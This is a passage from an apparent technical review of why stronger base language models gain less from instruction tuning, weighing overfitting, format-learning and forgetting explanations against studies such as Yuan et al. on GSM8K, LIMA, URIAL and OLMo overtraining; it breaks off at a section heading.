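Larger models do memorise faster. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text and counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top prediction. Larger models needed fewer passes to memorise 90% of the text, even when all sizes used the same learning rate.

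Their other results give less support to the overfitting account. Larger models memorised a greater share of the text before validation loss began to rise, and they forgot less of it afterwards. A large model can therefore memorise sooner without overfitting sooner. These experiments concerned pretraining, though, and may not apply to fine-tuning, which starts from a model that already predicts text well.

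Ruan and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The larger models began with a lower loss on unseen problems, but their loss rose faster with prolonged training. Accuracy still held up, because a mathematics problem usually has several valid solutions, and a model can reach the right answer while giving the reference solution a very low probability. In a separate run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on problems like those in the training data barely changed between the third and tenth epochs, while the average on six less similar tests fell by 2.1 points.

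### LLaMA models trained on school mathematics

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) give the fullest comparison of base models in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned seven LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models on the GSM8K training set, which has 7,473 problems with worked solutions, training each for three epochs at the same peak learning rate. The scores before tuning are Meta's, measured with eight worked examples in the prompt.

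| Base model | Few-shot score before | Score after tuning | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 11.0 | 35.9 | +24.9 | 28% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 14.6 | 41.6 | +27.0 | 32% |
| LLaMA 13B | 17.8 | 43.0 | +25.2 | 31% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 28.7 | 50.0 | +21.3 | 30% |
| LLaMA 33B | 35.6 | 54.6 | +19.0 | 30% |
| LLaMA 65B | 50.9 | 59.3 | +8.4 | 17% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 56.8 | 63.2 | +6.4 | 15% |

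(The 33B model is the one that Wang and colleagues call 30B.)

The gain falls from about 25 points at 7B to 19 at 33B and 6 at 70B. Measured as the share of errors removed, it stays at roughly 30% up to 33B and then halves. Yuan and colleagues single out the 33B model as overfitted, but by this second measure it benefited from the training as much as the weaker models did, which does not fit the overfitting account well.

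### Repeated solutions from the 33B model

Yuan and colleagues based that diagnosis on an attempt to make more training data. They had each of the five tuned models from 7B to 33B solve every training problem 100 more times, and discarded solutions with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic. From the rest they kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, so the same steps in a different order counted as a new solution. They then fine-tuned the original base model again on the old and new solutions.

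This raised the 7B and 13B models by 5 to 6 points, but the 33B model went from 54.6 to 54.5. On the training problems, about 89 of every 100 solutions from the tuned 33B model had been correct, compared with 53 to 72 for the smaller models. But it had produced only 2.8 distinct solutions per problem, while the smaller models produced about 5.2. Yuan and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted the training questions and had trouble finding other ways to solve them.

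Solutions from other models did help the 33B model. Training on a pool of 12.8 distinct solutions per problem from the four smaller models raised its score to 56.5, and adding its own solutions raised it to 57.9. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points on the 1,319-problem test, so the improvement is modest but probably real. It suggests that the 33B model could still learn from more varied data. The two largest models gained almost nothing from the full pool. The 65B model rose by 0.4 points and the 70B model by 1.6, while the 7B model rose by 13.2.

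The low number of distinct solutions may partly reflect how Yuan and colleagues sampled them. They used a temperature of 0.7 for every model, but a stronger model tends to put more probability on its top choices, so its samples vary less at the same temperature. When they raised the temperature to 1.0, the 33B model produced 4.8 distinct solutions per problem, close to the number from the smaller models. They did not search for the best temperature because sampling from the larger model took too long.

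The 33B model also continued to give varied answers to problems it had not seen. Taking the most common answer from 100 attempts at each test problem raised its score from 54.6 to 72.6. The same procedure raised the other tuned models' scores by 10 to 14 points. Voting adds nothing when every attempt at a problem gives the same answer, so the gain shows that the model's attempts varied. It may have memorised solutions to the training problems without much harm to its performance elsewhere.

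### The cost of extra passes

The overfitting account has stronger support in runs that Yuan and colleagues used only to choose a training length. When they trained on a fraction of GSM8K, they tried both three epochs and a longer run with as many updates as the full dataset required. For an eighth of the data (about 934 problems), the longer run was 24 epochs.

| Base model | 3 epochs on 934 problems | 24 epochs on 934 problems | Effect of extra passes | 3 epochs on all 7,473 |
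|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 16.5 | 17.9 | +1.4 | 35.9 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 21.8 | 20.8 | −1.0 | 41.6 |
| LLaMA 13B | 19.5 | 18.4 | −1.1 | 43.0 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 33.4 | 28.5 | −4.9 | 50.0 |
| LLaMA 33B | 39.3 | 31.6 | −7.7 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 46.0 | 35.8 | −10.2 | 59.3 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 57.8 | 38.9 | −18.9 | 63.2 |

The extra passes hurt stronger base models more. After 24 epochs, the 70B model scored 18 points below its few-shot score from before tuning. Repetition of the same 934 problems is a likelier cause than the number of updates, since the run on the full dataset used just as many updates and reached 63.2. Longer runs on a quarter or a half of the data also hurt the largest models most, though by less. The 70B model did better with the longer run only when it was trained on about 234 problems, because three passes over so few examples amount to only a handful of updates.

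Training for fewer epochs reversed most of this damage, but the strong models still benefited less from tuning than the weak ones. After three epochs on 934 problems, the 7B model scored 5.5 points above its few-shot baseline and the 70B model scored 1.0 above, while the 65B model was still 4.9 points below. Yuan and colleagues tried only two epoch counts for each fraction of the data, so a number in between may have worked better.

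### The benefit of more data

Yuan and colleagues found that more data helped stronger models less. They took the better of the two training lengths at each dataset size. Between an eighth of the data and all of it, each doubling added an average of 6.0 points at 7B, 5.1 at 33B, 4.4 at 65B and 1.8 at 70B. If overfitting were the main reason that strong models gain less, more data should help them most, because a larger dataset is harder to memorise and a model that sees each example fewer times has less opportunity to fit its quirks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that better models learned more of this reasoning in pretraining, so they have less to learn from the extra solutions.

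This result depends on how the training length is chosen and on how the gain is measured. If the number of updates stays fixed instead, going from 24 passes over 934 problems to three passes over all 7,473 adds 18 points at 7B and 24 at 70B, as the overfitting account predicts. With the better training length, going from an eighth of the data to all of it removed 22% of the 7B model's errors, 25% at both 33B and 65B, and 13% at 70B. So the evidence that extra data helps strong models less comes mainly from the 70B model, but there is no sign that it helps them more when the training length is reasonable.

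Overfitting can thus explain why strong models do badly after too many passes over too few problems, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they still gain little from a sensible amount of training.

### Computing the loss on prompts too

Yuan and colleagues trained their models on a single task. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, looked for overfitting on general instruction data. Their method computes the loss on the prompt as well as the response:

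$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{s=1}^{S} \log p_\theta(x_s \mid x_{<s}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x*₁ to *x*_S are the prompt tokens, and the sums exclude the chat template's fixed markers. The model now has to predict varied prompts as well as the responses, which should make it harder to simply memorize the responses.

One test of the method used LIMA, a hand-picked set of 1,030 examples. Including the prompt in the training loss raised the average loss on the training responses from 1.37 to 1.45 per token. On responses from a sample of a different and much larger instruction dataset, it lowered the loss from 1.32 to 1.17, which means the typical probability of the right token rose from about 27% to 31%. The model fit its training examples less closely and predicted new ones better, so it overfitted less, at least as measured by loss.

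The effect on tasks varied between datasets. The table shows LLaMA-2 7B's average over 18 benchmarks and its results on AlpacaEval 1.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The base model's benchmark average was 49.3.

| Dataset | Examples | Average response, in tokens | AlpacaEval win rate, ordinary → with prompt loss | Benchmark average, ordinary → with prompt loss |
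|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,030 | 443 | 33.1 → 32.9 | 48.8 → 49.6 |
| AlpaGasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 68 | 13.4 → 15.1 | 46.6 → 49.0 |
| AlpaGasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 57 | 21.5 → 30.8 | 45.5 → 48.0 |
| LESS TydiQA | 13,533 | 25 | 5.1 → 10.1 | 48.2 → 48.7 |
| LESS MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 8 | 4.4 → 9.8 | 47.2 → 47.8 |

Ordinary tuning on any of these datasets left the benchmark average below the base model's, and the prompt loss recovered some or all of the difference. To isolate the effect of dataset size, Shi and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from one large dataset and kept the prompts about ten times as long as the responses. The prompt loss improved the win rate more on smaller samples. Size was not the only factor, since the win rate did not improve on LIMA, the smallest dataset in the table. LIMA's responses are long and its prompts short, so the prompts add few tokens to the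 loss.

LIMA also casts doubt on the first step of the overfitting mechanism. Its average training loss of 1.37 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of only about 25%, far lower than if it had memorised the responses. When given its own training prompts, the tuned model produced responses that overlapped little with LIMA's, scoring 18 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. The scores for the other datasets in the table were between 61 and 72. A 7-billion-parameter model can apparently reproduce short responses much more readily than long ones, so the number of examples in a dataset is a poor guide to how easily a model will memorise it.

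The prompt loss may also work by keeping the model close to the kind of text it saw in pretraining, which would reduce forgetting instead of overfitting. Shi and colleagues tried to do this more directly by penalizing the model for moving its predictions away from the base model's. On AlpaGasus Dolly 9k, the penalty restored the benchmark average from 45.5 to 49.3, but it also prevented most of the tuning, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version of the test, fell from 2.28% to 0.04%.

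Shi and colleagues found that the prompt loss helped both LLaMA-2 13B and the much weaker OPT 6.7B, but they did not compare the size of the benefit across base models, so their results don't show whether stronger models overfit more.

### Longer training and two-step problems

Fine-tuning can also make a model too specialised in one kind of problem. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* uses its chained pairs of GSM8K problems to track Gemma 2 27B during fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model on GSM8K's human-written solutions and, separately, on correct solutions that the base model generated.

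*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* reports that in both cases, scores on the chained problems rose during the first 100 training steps and had dropped by step 400, while scores on ordinary GSM8K problems rose throughout. Someone who checked only the ordinary test would have seen steady progress and kept training after the broader skill began to decline.

This is a milder failure than the one in Yuan and colleagues' longest runs, where accuracy fell even on new problems of the familiar kind. It fits the idea that a capable model first learns something general and then something narrow. But the experiment can't show that strong models are more prone to this failure, because no smaller model was trained in the same way. The same researchers also compared released models and found the narrowest gains in the small ones.

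### The missing test on general instruction data

No published study appears to have tested the overfitting explanation directly on general instruction data. A direct test would tune base models of different strengths on the same small dataset, save checkpoints throughout, and check whether the stronger models' scores on new requests peak earlier and fall further. Yuan and colleagues came closest, but they used GSM8K, where every problem has the same format and a single correct answer. General instruction data covers many kinds of request, and a model that memorises one response may learn little that interferes with the others.

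The limited evidence on general instruction data gives little support to the overfitting account. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 general instructions. Its loss on unseen responses was much higher after ten epochs than after one, but its win rate on open-ended requests rose from 5.9% to 10.8%. InstructGPT's ratings also kept improving long after its validation loss began to rise. Each result comes from a single model or model family, so neither shows whether a stronger base model would have fared worse.

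Overfitting to a small dataset also does not easily explain the clearest example of the pattern, the shrinking MMLU gain in the LLaMA models that Wang and colleagues tuned, because their dataset was not small. Other results point the opposite way. In Wei and colleagues' capacity account, tuning hurts small models most. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that stronger base models improved across several subjects after training on long mathematical solutions, while weaker ones mostly copied the solutions' length. They saw clear overfitting only under a deliberately aggressive training schedule.

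### Predictions of the overfitting account

This view predicts that strong models will memorise an instruction dataset in fewer passes, and that their performance on new requests will start to fall sooner as a result. Faster memorisation alone would not confirm the view, since large models may be able to memorise more before memorising does harm. Testing it therefore requires tracking task scores as well as validation loss.

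The overfitting view also predicts that stopping training earlier will restore much of a strong model's gain. If each model were scored at its own best checkpoint, the gap between the gains of weak and strong models should narrow or disappear. If strong models instead gain less because they have little left to learn, the gap should remain even at those checkpoints. Forgetting is harder to distinguish from overfitting this way, because a shorter run would limit both. But forgetting could lower scores on unrelated tasks during the first pass through the data, before the model has seen any example twice.

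Finally, if strong models overfit small datasets, extra data should help them more than it helps weak models, provided the new examples are as good as the old ones and the number of updates stays the same. Evidence from outside GSM8K is mixed. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that the benefit of extra examples depended mostly on the dataset and little on model size. For long worked reasoning, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports better results from repeating a smaller dataset than from using a larger one for the same number of updates.

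## The view that strong models have little left to learn from instruction tuning

A strong base model can gain little from instruction tuning even when nothing goes wrong in training. On this view, tuning mostly teaches a model which of its abilities to use and how to format its answers. A strong model can already infer this from a few examples in the prompt, or has learned it from instructions in its pretraining data, so it scores high before tuning. The best evidence is a comparison of 56 base models, in which newer models no longer outscored older ones once all of them had trained on the same task data.

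### How a lesson in format could shrink the gain

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, of which a weaker model can solve 50 and a stronger one 90. Given a prompt with worked examples, the weaker model gets credit for only 30 of its 50 and the stronger one for 85 of its 90, because the scorer rejects the format of the rest. If tuning fixes the format completely and teaches nothing else, the weaker model gains 20 points and the stronger one 5.

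Without the worked examples, the stronger model can gain more from tuning. If each model gives an acceptable answer to only half of the problems it could solve, they start at 25 and 45, and tuning adds 25 and 45 points. So tuning that mainly teaches format helps the stronger model less only if that model has already picked up the format from the prompt or from pretraining. Where it has not, as may be true of open-ended requests to an untuned LLaMA, this view allows the gain to grow with strength.

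### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment (training it to behave like a helpful assistant) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

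Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew the other 50 from an existing instruction dataset. The requests varied widely, but the responses were similar in style. Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 new requests with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

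A smaller experiment with conversations supports the hypothesis more directly. After training only on single exchanges, the model gave excellent replies in 45% of the turns across ten conversations and failed in 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues added 30 example conversations and trained it again. The share of excellent replies rose to 76%, and the model failed in 1 of 46 turns. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so it probably had most of this ability already.

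None of this shows that stronger models gain less. The comparisons left out the untuned LLaMA, so they don't measure how much tuning improved it. Zhou and colleagues varied the amount of data only with LLaMA 7B, and up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of its responses. Even this fairly weak model had stopped benefiting from more examples of the same kind.

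### Steering a base model with a prompt

If tuning mainly changes format, a tuned model and its base should choose the same words most of the time. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this with 1,000 requests to the chat version of Llama-2 7B. At each position in a response, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat version had chosen. That token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words that express style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and were more common early in a response.

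Agreement on most tokens does not prove that the remaining changes are simple. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weak chess program that might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, though finding and correcting the other 5% could be very complicated. The base model in this test was also continuing a response that the chat version had begun, which made agreement easier.

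Lin and colleagues therefore tried to get good responses from base models without further training. They wrote a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, that describes a helpful assistant and gives three example exchanges. GPT-4 rated the responses to 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the responses to 200 harmful requests for safety. The table shows the average of the six ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

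| Base model | Base, plain prompt | Base, URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Tuning appears to add 1.57 points at 7B and 1.34 at 70B when compared with a plain prompt, but compared with URIAL, it adds only 0.14 at 7B and lowers the score by 0.07 at 70B. The tuned 7B model's remaining lead came almost entirely from safety, and the base model with URIAL scored slightly higher on helpfulness. URIAL also beat tuning on Mistral 7B, which is the same size as Llama-2 7B but a stronger base model. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning matters less when the base model is well pretrained.

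The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the two Llama-2 chat models had been through reinforcement learning as well as SFT, and Mistral's tuned version may have lost because its tuning was poor. An engaging style also earns higher ratings, and Lin and colleagues deliberately wrote their examples in that style. When they gave Llama-2 7B ordinary examples with plain answers instead, it averaged only 3.18. The clearest result is that the baseline matters a lot, since one prompt accounted for about nine-tenths of the apparent gain even in the weakest model.

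### Instruction following from other kinds of training

Hewitt and colleagues tested how little a base model needs in order to follow instructions. They altered two base models in various ways and compared each altered model with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred the altered model, so 50% would mean equal quality.

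| Change to the base model | Llama-2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Training on LIMA's responses without the requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Training on school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

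A model tuned only on responses never sees the requests they answer. It still came close to the ordinary model, so it must have learned in pretraining how requests and responses go together. Hewitt and colleagues tested this directly by measuring how often a model gives a request's own response a higher probability than a response to another request. Untuned Llama-2 7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. The base model fails to follow instructions because it gives other text, such as another question, a higher probability than either response.

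The hand-written rules leave the model's weights alone and adjust its probabilities as it writes:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)$$

Here *w* is a possible next token and *x* is the text so far. The first rule steadily raises the probability of ending the response, the second penalises tokens the model has already used, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 specific tokens by fixed amounts. None of the rules refers to the request, but together they raised the win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%.

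That is still far from 50%, so ordinary tuning does add something. The results also do little to explain why strong models gain less than weak ones. OLMo 7B is the weaker of the two base models, and its developers did not knowingly include instruction data in its pretraining. Training on responses alone still worked as well for it as for the stronger model, so even fairly weak base models seem able to match responses to requests.

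### Instruction data in pretraining

Many developers now give a base model some of this training before instruction tuning begins. To prepare Olmo 3 for instruction tuning, Ettinger and colleagues included 1.1 billion tokens from the Tülu 3 instruction data and 5 billion from Flan in its 100-billion-token midtraining stage. Together these are about 6% of the total and roughly 8,000 times as many tokens as LIMA contains. Another 8% is worked reasoning and 14% is synthetic questions and answers.

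The German-English model Soofi S was pretrained on more instruction data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that instruction data made up 3.5% of the main pretraining phase, or about 700 billion tokens, and 8.5% of the next phase, in a training run of about 27 trillion tokens. Its source-by-source counts are nearly twice as high, apparently because they categorize some of the data differently. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA also included general, scientific and coding instructions in its pretraining mixture.

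Some recipes build instruction tuning into base-model training. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns web documents into about 300 billion tokens of instructions and answers, and pretrains models on those instead of the original text. *Closing the Loop* (2026) ends base-model training with about 100 billion tokens of instruction-response pairs and computes the loss only on the responses. SFT uses the same objective, so these "base" models have in effect already been instruction-tuned.

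*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites studies in which models needed considerably less tuning later when instruction data made up about 1% of their midtraining examples. If this holds widely, models trained this way learn during midtraining some of what they would otherwise learn from instruction tuning.

### Fifty-six base models before and after the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this earlier exposure could matter. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models at November 2023, around the time when developers began to mention practices such as putting instruction data into pretraining, and fitted

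$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in pretraining, and *r* is the score from guessing. Below the threshold *c*ₑ, models do no better than guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead when both have had the same amount of pretraining computation. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

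They then fine-tuned every model for three epochs on the same data for each test. The models trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained much more, and some that had scored no better than guessing rose by more than ten points.

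The newer models were therefore stronger before tuning, gained less from it and finished level with the older ones. This is the expected result if they had already learned what the tuning teaches. If overfitting were the cause, it would have had to cancel the newer models' lead almost exactly on two unrelated tests, even though the datasets were not small.

Most developers of recent models have not published their pretraining data, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested the effect of task data directly. They trained a group of older models on the task data for one epoch and compared them with the same models without that training. The trained models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the lead that newer models had. When both groups were then trained on the task data, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

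This explanation has two limits. The fine-tuning data closely matched the tests, whereas general instruction data covers many kinds of request. More importantly, the comparison is between newer and older models with equal computation, so it does not explain why LLaMA 65B gained less than LLaMA 7B, since Meta pretrained both on much the same data. For those models, the view holds only if the larger one picks up more from ordinary text and from the prompt.

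### What a low score before tuning measures

Each MMLU question lists four possible answers, and the model picks a letter. A "cloze" version leaves out the list and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues switched MMLU to the cloze version, the newer models' lead shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8. They concluded that newer models score higher largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they have more knowledge.

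The researchers found the reverse on ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), two tests that normally use the cloze method. The newer models had no clear lead on either test in that format, but they led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Fine-tuning all the models on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks removed nearly all of this advantage.

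A weak model can thus score low on MMLU partly because it fails to handle lettered options. Worked examples do not always fix this, since many older models still scored no better than guessing when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put five in every MMLU prompt. The Tülu results look similar. Adding five examples did not change LLaMA 7B's gain from instruction tuning, but it turned LLaMA 65B's small gain into a loss. A weak model may need training to learn a format that a strong model can pick up from the prompt.

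Some models that score no better than guessing may therefore have learned a fair amount in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² operations of pretraining, roughly the amount used for Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 multiple-choice examples, they began to do so at about 6×10²⁰ operations, the amount used for Pythia 410M.

Pretraining can also teach the multiple-choice format. Ettinger and colleagues had a language model rewrite Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions. Using these questions for half of a 10-billion-token training run raised the MMLU score by 3 points over a run on web text alone. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes a language model that fills in missing words. The model recognises multiple-choice questions without any tuning, which the paper attributes to instruction data that made up 2.5% of its pretraining.

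### Ceilings and new skills

A small gain on an easy test is poor evidence that a model has nothing left to learn. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA's base model scored 97.4 on ARC Challenge before any post-training, so tuning could have added at most 2.6 points. Munjal and colleagues found that the Kimi K2 base model solved 97.9% of GSM8K problems within 20 attempts. Tuning could make such models considerably better at science or mathematics without raising these scores much.

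Harder tests leave more room for improvement. The same NVIDIA base model scored 50.0 on GPQA, which consists of hard science questions. But a low score does not always mean a model has much to gain. The model scored only 48.6 on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and four rival base models scored between 48 and 52. Models that do so well on ARC Challenge probably know the answers, so the test's format or scoring method may be lowering their scores.

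However, score ceilings do not explain the original pattern. LLaMA 65B scored far below the maximum on MMLU and still gained almost nothing, perhaps because general instruction data did not teach the facts it lacked.

The more serious objection is that post-training can add real ability, especially in reasoning. Lin and colleagues accept that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still need tuning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than earlier work on alignment suggested. In the Rufus-Air recipe, reinforcement learning after SFT raised an already strong model's GPQA score by more than 7 points. On school mathematics, tuning on the Tülu data cut errors by as large a share in LLaMA 65B as in LLaMA 7B. So strong models plausibly have little left to learn about an assistant's manner or a test's format, but this is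 much less plausible for multi-step reasoning.

Olmo 3 also raises doubt about whether instruction data in pretraining only teaches a model earlier what tuning would teach it anyway. If so, the data's benefit should disappear after tuning, as it did for Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Ettinger and colleagues instead found that the gains from improving their midtraining mixture lasted through tuning. Between the first and fifth versions of the mixture, the base model's average rose from 49.7 to 53.1, and the average after instruction tuning, on a different set of tests, rose from 35.2 to 37.3. They had also changed the mathematics and coding data, so the instruction data may not have caused these gains.

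### Where the gain should come back

If strong models have little left to learn, they should gain less than weak ones at every dataset size, and more data of the same kind should not close the gap. Stronger LLaMA models gained less from each doubling of the GSM8K data, which fits this prediction, but the result comes from a single task.

The gap should narrow when a better prompt or a cloze test removes the weak model's trouble with format. It should also depend on the pretraining data. If two base models have the same size and training compute, the one that saw no instruction data should gain more from instruction tuning.

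Strong models should benefit from tuning again when the data teaches something pretraining did not. A test could use a newly invented programming language or the commands of an unreleased tool, with problems too hard for any base model to solve from a few examples. Strong models should then gain at least as much as weak ones, and probably more, because they have more related knowledge to build on.

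This view cannot explain why tuning would lower a model's scores. A model with nothing left to learn should keep its score, but tuning lowered LLaMA 65B's scores on BBH and, with five examples in the prompt, on MMLU. If those drops are more than noise or a change in answer format, tuning must also have damaged some of the model's abilities.

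## The view that fine-tuning overwrites what strong models already know

Instruction tuning changes the same weights that store what a model learned in pretraining, so it can damage old abilities while teaching new ones. On this view, a strong model gains less because the damage cancels more of the benefit. The best evidence comes from OLMo-1B, a small model that performed worse after instruction tuning when it had been pretrained for longer. But larger models often lose a smaller share of their correct answers than small ones do, so forgetting explains the effect of long pretraining better than the effect of size.

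### Answers gained and answers lost

Tuning changes a model's test score by the number of answers it corrects minus the number it breaks. Suppose a weaker model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, and tuning corrects 15 answers and breaks 3. A stronger model answers 80 correctly, and tuning corrects 8 and breaks 7. The weaker model gains 12 points and the stronger one gains 1, although tuning taught the stronger model a fair amount.

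Besides having more correct answers to lose, a strong model may suffer more harm from the same change to its weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express this with an approximation. Write θ for the base model's weights, Δ for the change that tuning makes to them, and *L* for the pretraining loss. Then

$$L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

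Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction that tuning moves the weights. The formula omits the slope because long pretraining has brought it close to zero. The damage quadruples when the weights move twice as far and doubles when the curvature doubles.

This formula doesn't depend on how often the model sees an example, so forgetting, unlike overfitting, doesn't require repeated examples. In their experiments on small models, Watts and colleagues stopped every fine-tuning run after one epoch or 10 million tokens, whichever came first, and still measured clear forgetting. The pretraining loss also rose when they added random noise to the weights or rounded them to 4 bits, neither of which involves training examples to overfit.

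### Longer pretraining of OLMo-1B

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints that the Allen Institute for AI had saved while pretraining OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They instruction-tuned each checkpoint separately on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour, and on the Tülu mixture. For each checkpoint they tried several learning rates and kept the model that did best on the tuning task itself.

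Before tuning, OLMo-1B always improved with more pretraining. After tuning on Anthropic-HH, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It performed roughly as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this decline "catastrophic overtraining", and they saw it with both instruction datasets beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens of pretraining.

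Training the same checkpoints to answer questions about images gave more mixed results. Scores on the image task kept improving with longer pretraining, but the drops in some text benchmark scores also grew. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the models pretrained for longer ended up worse than those pretrained for less time.

The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had seen about 430 tokens per parameter by then, while OLMo-1B had seen about 2,500 when the effect began. If the effect depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would need around 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point. Springer and colleagues leave open whether the effect would appear in OLMo-7B with more pretraining.

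Springer and colleagues point out that the OLMo-1B comparison also has a confound. All the checkpoints came from one training run, and its developers lowered the learning rate as the run went on, so the later checkpoints had seen more text and trained at a lower rate.

### Adding noise to the weights

To remove the confound, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise to the finished weights:

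$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2 \Sigma)$$

Σ scales the noise to each weight's spread before pretraining, and γ sets the noise's overall strength. The researchers measured the damage as the rise in perplexity (a version of the average loss) on web text.

At a given noise strength, models with more pretraining degraded more. Early in pretraining, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, so extra tokens still improved the noisy model. Later, the sensitivity grew faster, and extra tokens made the noisy model worse. This reversal came sooner when the noise was stronger.

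Springer and colleagues also analysed a simple linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Write σₙ for the size of the *n*th feature and *d* for the number of dimensions. Learning the feature removes σₙ² from the error, but it also gives the noise something new to disturb, which adds 2*d*γ²σₙ. The error after noise therefore changes by roughly

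$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

This is negative for the large features learned early, so the network improves. Once σₙ falls below 2*d*γ², each new feature makes the network worse overall. In this toy case, at least, learning increasingly fine detail makes a model fragile.

Fine-tuning had much the same effect as noise. With a fixed learning rate, it raised perplexity on web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer. When Springer and colleagues instead picked the best learning rate for each task, very long pretraining still worsened perplexity on web text after tuning on four of the six tasks, and worsened perplexity on the task itself for two of the six. A smaller learning rate could delay the damage, but the model then learned less of the new task.

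### Sharpness and the learning rate

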